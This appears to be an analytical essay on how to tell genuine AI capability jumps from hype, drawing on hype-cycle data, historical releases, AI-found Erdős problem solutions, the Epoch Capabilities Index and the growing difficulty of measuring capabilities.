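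Part of the disagreement probably comes from what researchers measure. Attention to anything new tends to rise and then fall, so it is easy to find a peak in news coverage, patents or internet searches. But buyers and investors need to know whether the technology recovers afterwards, and The Economist's figures on that are discouraging. The choice of starting point also matters. Jenson writes that nearly every innovation has gone through the cycle, including mobile phones, which disappointed people who tried to use the web on them around 2000. But the number of people with a mobile phone climbed steadily through the same years.

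*Modeling Hype*, a 2026 conference paper, calls the evidence mixed and uses a simulation to show how expectations, media attention and technical progress could together produce the curve. The simulation makes the cycle plausible but can't show how often it happens.

The curve also doesn't help anyone at the peak predict whether a technology will last. Nobody can identify the peak until expectations have fallen, and until then the curve looks the same whether or not the technology will recover. Investors can't count on a recovery from the trough either, since The Economist estimates that a technology there has only a 40% chance of one.

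Gartner's hype curve is a poor guide to capability. According to *AI Perception vs. Reality*, Gartner estimated in November 2024 that hype for generative AI had just passed its peak. That may have been right about expectations, but AI models' time horizons on software tasks kept growing quickly afterwards.

### Why people underestimate AI

The Economist ended its 2024 article by suggesting that "easy come, easy go" was a better guide to AI's future than the hype cycle. It noted that the share of American companies using AI to produce goods and services had slipped from 5.4% to 5.1%, and that leading AI companies' share prices had fallen 10% from their peak. At about that time, OpenAI expected revenue of $3.7 billion for the year, according to CFG. By July 2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was running at $100 billion a year. The Economist allowed that AI could still revolutionise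 the world, but it gave too much weight to a small dip over a few months.

People often make such mistakes because they judge AI by outdated models. If time horizons double every five months, an opinion formed a year ago is out of date by a factor of about five, and one formed two years ago by a factor of about 28. Formal research has a similar problem because experiments take months to run and publish. People may also have little experience with AI. CFG cites a survey from around the start of 2025 in which only about a third of American adults had ever used a chatbot.

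Some weaknesses last longer, though. Models in late 2026 were still poor at work that depends on judgement, so someone who noticed this in 2024 would have been right to expect it to last. The best way to check whether a weakness remains is to keep a list of tasks that models fail and retry them on each new model, as Taylor did with the word puzzle.

People also treat earlier false alarms as proof that the latest alarm is false. *AI Perception vs. Reality* says that all hype bubbles eventually burst because the essence of hype is that it goes beyond reality. That is true by definition, so it can't help anyone decide whether a particular claim is hype. The failures of Lisp machines and AutoGPT are good reasons to doubt the people who praised them, but they are weak evidence about a model that works differently.

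Even ignoring all the technical differences, the next claim could still be true after a run of false ones. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success after a run of failures by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After nine false alarms, it gives the next claim a 1 in 11 chance of being true. By the same rule, someone who dismisses the next ten claims will probably be right about each one, but has a 50% chance of dismissing at least one true claim.

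The third cause is mistaking exponential growth for linear growth. In the 1970s the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a series of rapidly growing numbers and asked them to extend it. Most gave answers that were far too low. Todd, who follows AI professionally, made a version of this mistake with benchmark scores, so knowing about exponential growth doesn't fully prevent the error.

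The opposite mistake is to assume that exponential growth will continue. The spread of a new product usually follows an *S-curve*, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off near a ceiling, and some technical trends do the same. Early on, an S-curve is almost impossible to tell from an exponential. On a standard S-curve, something that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is still growing at 90% of its original percentage rate. Few measurements of AI are precise enough to detect a slowdown that small, so a trend could be only a few doublings from its ceiling with no sign of it in the data.

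## Which signs separated capability jumps from hype

A manager with a budget or a student choosing a course usually has to judge a release within weeks, before anyone knows whether customers will keep paying for it or whether progress is about to level off. Some evidence does exist by then. The table grades eight releases on six signs that might separate a capability jump from a false alarm, and on attention (stars, views and sign-ups) for comparison. "Later" means the evidence took more than about two months to appear.

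| Release | Independent test on unseen tasks | Outsiders got the promised result | Reliable in long unattended runs | Output easy to check | Continued paid use | Changed habits among people with nothing to sell | Attention | Real jump? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCON, 1980 | Partly | Not tried | Not tried | Yes | Later, yes | Later, yes | Low | Yes, at one task |
| Watson for Oncology | None | Later, no | Not tried | No | Later, mixed | Later, a few | High | No |
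| Messaging bots, 2016 | Later, failed | Later, no | Later, no | Yes | Later, no | No | High | No |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Informal only | Yes | No | Mostly | Later, yes | Yes | Very high | A small one |
| AutoGPT, 2023 | Later, failed | No | No | Partly | No sign | No sign | Very high | No |
| Devin, 2024 | Later, mostly failed | Later, no | Later, no | Yes | Later, some | Later, some | High | No |
| Reflection 70B, 2024 | Failed | No | Not claimed | Yes | No sign | No sign | High | No |
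| Coding agents, late 2025 | Passed | Yes | Partly | Yes | Later, yes | Yes | High | Yes |

Some of these grades are debatable. For example, DEC's specialists checked XCON on 50 recent orders, but DEC also hoped to use it, so that test was only partly independent.

Outsiders' results matched the last column most closely. Within two months of each release, outsiders knew that ChatGPT could write a passable essay, that the coding agents of late 2025 could finish long tasks, that AutoGPT got stuck in loops, and that Reflection 70B didn't match its published scores. Continued payment is also convincing evidence, but in every row it came too late to help anyone deciding in the first weeks.

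Eight chosen cases can't validate a rule. If someone had filled in the table by tossing coins, any given column would match at least seven of the eight outcomes about 3.5% of the time, but at least one of the seven columns would do so about 22% of the time. The real table is weaker evidence than this calculation implies, because whoever fills it in already knows how each episode ended. Independent tests were also bound to match the outcomes well, since the definition of a capability jump requires them. Looking for cases where each sign misled people is more useful.

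### Attention

Seven of the eight releases drew a lot of attention, and two of those seven (29%) were jumps, slightly less than the 38% for all eight. The comparison is biased against attention as a sign of a jump because the list consists mostly of famous releases, but it shows that false alarms can easily become famous.

Sign-ups predicted ChatGPT's adoption, but AutoGPT's 100,000 GitHub stars did not predict its adoption, probably because giving a star takes one click and doesn't require running the program. People who sign up for a chatbot usually try it, so many sign-ups mean many people have the chance to find a use for it. Buying a device takes more commitment, yet Amazon's 100 million Alexa devices did not lead to habitual use that made Amazon money. The number of people who return after a month is probably a much better sign than the number who start.

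A more recent example is Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which some users of the social network X declared the best model in the world in November 2026. Kan and colleagues ranked it sixth on GDPx, their benchmark of economically valuable work. It scored 10.1%, while GPT-6.2 Astra, which the same users had been criticising, scored 19.3%. Kan and colleagues think that opinion on X reflects how pleasant a model is to work with, because few people who post there give it problems hard enough to reveal its limits. They have a benchmark to promote, so they gain if readers distrust informal opinion. Even if their explanation is right, a pleasant model may well be the better choice for someone with ordinary tasks, so the enthusiasts could be right about their own work.

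### Where the other signs mislead

A system can pass a fair test and still fall out of use. Gill found that missed technical or economic targets did not explain why companies abandoned so many of the expert systems of 1987. A test at release measures what a program can do at the time, but it doesn't show who will maintain it in its fourth year.

A model can also score high because it was trained on tasks like those in the test. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay about METR's time horizons, points out that the original chart included only six tasks that take people two to four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests. Descriptions of the tasks are public, so a developer could train a model on such contests and lengthen its time horizon without improving it at much else. The essay doesn't show that anyone did this, but with so few tasks it could happen by accident.

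One remedy is to repeat the test on something too new to be in the training data. Epoch AI measures how well models play the strategy game *Slay the Spire*, which came out nearly a decade ago and which people have discussed at length online. In six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. To find out how much of this was memory, the researchers had the models play the sequel, which came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting and 17% at the original's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a model that relied entirely on remembered advice should have done very badly at the new game. (Top human players win about 95% and 85%.)

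Long unattended runs are a good sign only if the agent finishes the work, which AutoGPT rarely did. People who say an agent "worked for nine hours" are reporting only how long it ran.

Payment is a poor sign of capability when the buyer isn't the user, or when the buyer only hopes the product will work. Hospitals paid for Watson for Oncology although nobody had tested whether it helped patients. Spending by AI companies on AI deserves extra skepticism. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has soared, but OpenAI sells coding agents and has several reasons to use its own besides how well they work.

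Claims of a capability jump are harder to dismiss as hype when people with nothing to sell change their habits. Stewart also reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and METR (2026) found that many developers now run several agents at once. But a habit shows only that people like a tool. The developers in METR's 2025 trial kept using one that had slowed them down.

Unlike the other signs, easily checked output doesn't indicate whether a release is a capability jump or hype. The bots of 2016 had it, since customers could tell whether they got the shirt, and so did Reflection 70B. But it does affect how long an exaggerated claim can last. Outsiders exposed Reflection 70B within a week, while Watson for Oncology sold for years.

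### Ten Erdős problems that people had already solved

Mathematics offers an unusually good comparison, because OpenAI made two similar announcements a year apart and only the second was right.

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left thousands of unsolved problems in more than a thousand papers. In early 2023 Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician, began collecting them on a website for personal use, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). By August 2025 Bloom had listed nearly 1,000 and marked each as open or solved.

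The false claim of October 2025 began with a modest-sounding post, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. The mathematician Mark Sellke followed it by writing, accurately, that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrongly announced that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" (Fortune, 2025). Bloom, who runs the site that lists the problems, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". The Decoder explains that "open" on the site only means that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. OpenAI's staff deleted most of the posts and admitted the mistake.

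The site's history gave reason to be suspicious. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, Bloom changed 111 problems from open to solved, and some of the solutions were already years old, so an "open" label was weak evidence that a problem was unsolved. GPT-5 had still done something useful, because finding a forgotten paper that uses a different name and notation can take a specialist days. OpenAI's executive could have truthfully said that GPT-5 was useful for literature searches, but instead announced a much larger capability.

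### The proofs of 2026

The same mistake happened again within weeks, on a smaller scale. Kevin Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, had been giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a solution to Problem 333, which they believed was the first that a language model had found entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto apologised and asked everyone to search the literature more carefully.

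By January 4, Barreto and Price had a solution to Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. Barreto checked the logic with Aristotle, a tool from the start-up Harmonic. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify such solutions himself, so without outside checks the pair could not have told a success like 728 from a failure.

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly the same distance apart. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. OpenAI published the result with comments from nine leading mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers, who wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a top journal "without any hesitation". Within weeks, other mathematicians had improved the result, and a group that included Bloom had used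 related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. This later work is stronger evidence of a capability jump than the praise, because a wrong or trivial proof wouldn't have helped these mathematicians.

On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined the release within days:

| | OpenAI's release of October 2026 |
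|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | About 4,000 |
| Problems with a result | 372 |
| Full solutions | 63% of the 372 |
| Special cases only | 27% of the 372 |
| Complete machine-checked proof | 42% of the 372 |
| Withdrawn by October 10 | 3 |
| Repaired by October 10 | 14 |

Withdrawing three results out of 372 is a failure rate of under 1%. All ten problems in Weil's post turned out to have been solved already.

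Mathematicians had to check three things about each result. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, can establish that the proof is valid. A person has to confirm that the statement in Lean's language means the same as the original problem, and someone has to check that the problem hadn't already been solved. The solutions GPT-5 found in 2025 were presumably valid, since they came from published papers, but they weren't new.

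It is easier to establish that a proof is new when the problem is famous. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. Dozens of specialists had worked towards a proof, and it is hard to imagine that all of them had overlooked one in the literature. Only one or two people may know whether an obscure Erdős problem is still open. Someone judging a future announcement could therefore start by asking how many people would have noticed an earlier solution.

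People with no commercial interest in the results reacted within two days. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that one result had seemed "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two problems that had seemed unrelated. But independent experts don't always stay independent. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine who praised the unit distance proof in May, announced in July that he was joining OpenAI.

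The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that Lean had certified the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but that humans had apparently understood almost none of the 372 proofs so far. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper too badly written to read without AI help. Aaronson also knew of no direct practical uses for the results. Machine checking settled the capability claim in this case, but it can't show how useful the proofs will be to mathematicians or anyone else.

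### Counting attempts as well as successes

OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a rate of 9%, or about 6% counting only full solutions. In May a Google DeepMind team reported solving 9 of 353 Erdős problems, or 2.5%, at a few hundred dollars per problem. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, AI had solved 3 of the 50 problems in an open-problems benchmark by August, mostly the less interesting ones. Even 2.5% is remarkable for problems that people had failed to solve, but such a model will probably still fail on any particular open problem a mathematician gives it.

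The First Proof project ran a more controlled test. Thirty mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI answers to ten research problems. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that four AI systems between them earned passing grades on seven of the ten. Someone using only one of the systems could have gotten fewer.

All these figures depend on who chose the problems. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, avoided this by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them, then checking the status of each. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a whole year was four. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on November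 20 with internal Claude models.

djbinder also tested the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a computer might do by brute search. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the suspicion was wrong.

The same method had given a much weaker result four months earlier. METR's *Q* (2026), a research note from August, checked several well-known lists of open problems and found only three problems that someone had solved with AI that year. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration, which was a reasonable reading at the time. The note also quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who predicted that month that by the end of 2026 people would have "at least a million" proven conjectures and solved problems, and that about 99% of current questions would have answers. Most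 of djbinder's 100 were still open in December, so that forecast will almost certainly fail. An expert with no product to promote can badly overestimate the speed of progress even during a real capability jump.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most fields have no list of famous problems, so observers rely on benchmarks, which measure different things and become less useful as models approach the maximum score. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. Google DeepMind funded the paper that explains the approach.

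The index gives each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI relates them with this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still get comparable scores if other models took both tests, because those results show which test was harder. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

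The slope explains why some benchmarks seem to show sudden leaps. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. At that rate, scores rise from 20% to 80% in about eleven months on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML. The same improvement would therefore look like a breakthrough to someone who watched only ARC-AGI and like steady progress to someone who watched only WeirdML.

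Models without reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found improvement of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after. In both analyses, the pace nearly doubled or more than doubled, but at different times. If the speedup came in April, the reasoning models released in September can't have started it.

#### Telling a release above the trend from one on it

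Models that only keep pace with the trend still set new records every few months. A release is above the trend only if its model scores higher than the trend predicts for its release date.

Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, scored 174. Fifteen months earlier, GPT-5 had scored 150. Growth of 14 points a year from that score predicts about 168, and starting from o1-mini or o1 instead predicts 167 or 169. Fable 5.2 was therefore about six points above the trend, or five months ahead of it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also concluded that the model beat the earlier trend, but cautioned that it was only one data point.

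The caution is sensible, because a single high score on the index has been misleading before. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored six points more than o1-mini had three months earlier, while the trend implied a gain of less than four. The next record, Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, added only two points in a similar period, so anyone who announced an acceleration in December would have been wrong by spring. Two or three releases in a row above the trend would be much better evidence of an acceleration.

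Scores also change after a release. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave the model a score of 166, which had risen to 169 by late October. That three-point change is half of Fable 5.2's lead over the trend. Because scores shift like this, small differences between models mean little, and Epoch now publishes the probability that one model is actually better than another. It gives Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which had tied with Astra in October.

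A single score can also obscure a jump in one field. Lee reports that Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software, below Fable 5.1's 167. Mathematicians and programmers could therefore have reached different but accurate conclusions about the release.

*General capability* makes the more basic objection that the size of a point depends on the statistical model, as with IQ, so a rise from 160 to 170 may not be the same improvement as one from 130 to 140. The essay also warns that developers and benchmarks influence each other. The 2024 acceleration appears in both the ECI and METR's time horizons, but a shared flaw in the tests could have produced it in both, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Nguyen and Fithian found that the units of time horizons are uneven too.

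Results outside the benchmarks suggest that progress did speed up, at least on tasks whose answers can be checked. But the index's two top models still failed Hong's November test, which is a reason not to treat the index as a measure of useful work.

### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

In a November 2026 update for METR, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the AI capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Independent tests are probably the best early way to tell a capability jump from hype, but they become less reliable as capabilities get harder to measure.

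Part of the problem is that tests become too easy to measure newer models, as METR's original set did. The ECI has a similar limit. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, and a model that gets nearly everything right has few such scores.

Writing harder tests is slow and expensive because people have to do the tasks first. If METR wanted 50 tasks of 40 hours each, and two people to attempt each one, it would need 4,000 hours of skilled work, or about two working years. Cotra notes that evaluators often estimate the time for long tasks instead, which makes the results less reliable. Even measured times depend on how evaluators treat people's failed attempts. When ErnestScribbler accounted for these, the models' time horizons rose by 28–47%.

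Many of the remaining tasks also have no answer that a program can check. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more open-ended tasks and wasn't surprised that models did worse on them. But human grading takes longer, and graders disagree. An outsider's verdict on the next release may therefore arrive months late, after people have already had to react to the release.

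Counting what people achieve with AI avoids some of these difficulties. METR's note from August compared discovery rates in several fields:

| Measure | Before | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported flaws in cURL, a file-transfer program | 9 in 2025 | 36 by June 24 |
| Reported flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by August 5 |
| Flaws in Microsoft's security updates | 1,243 in 2025 | 1,927 by August 11 |
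| New combinatorics papers | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Strength of Stockfish, a chess program | About 50 rating points a year | No faster |

The increase in reported security flaws fits what Anthropic said in April about Mythos, but people may also be finding more flaws because they are looking harder. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million of free use for this. Only 26 of Microsoft's 1,927 flaws carry any mark of AI involvement. The harm has grown much more slowly than the number of discoveries. According to figures that METR quotes from the security company VulnCheck, flaws that attackers are known to have exploited rose 10% in the first half of 2026, while reported flaws rose 45%.

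METR was most surprised by optimisation, where success is easy to measure and AI should do well. In January 2026 researchers reported that a simple AI method had set new records on all five optimisation problems they tried. METR then examined seven long-running public records of such progress, from chess programs to file compression, and by August progress had not clearly sped up in any of them. The AI companies may be keeping their discoveries secret, or the five problems may have been easier to improve on than the seven METR examined.
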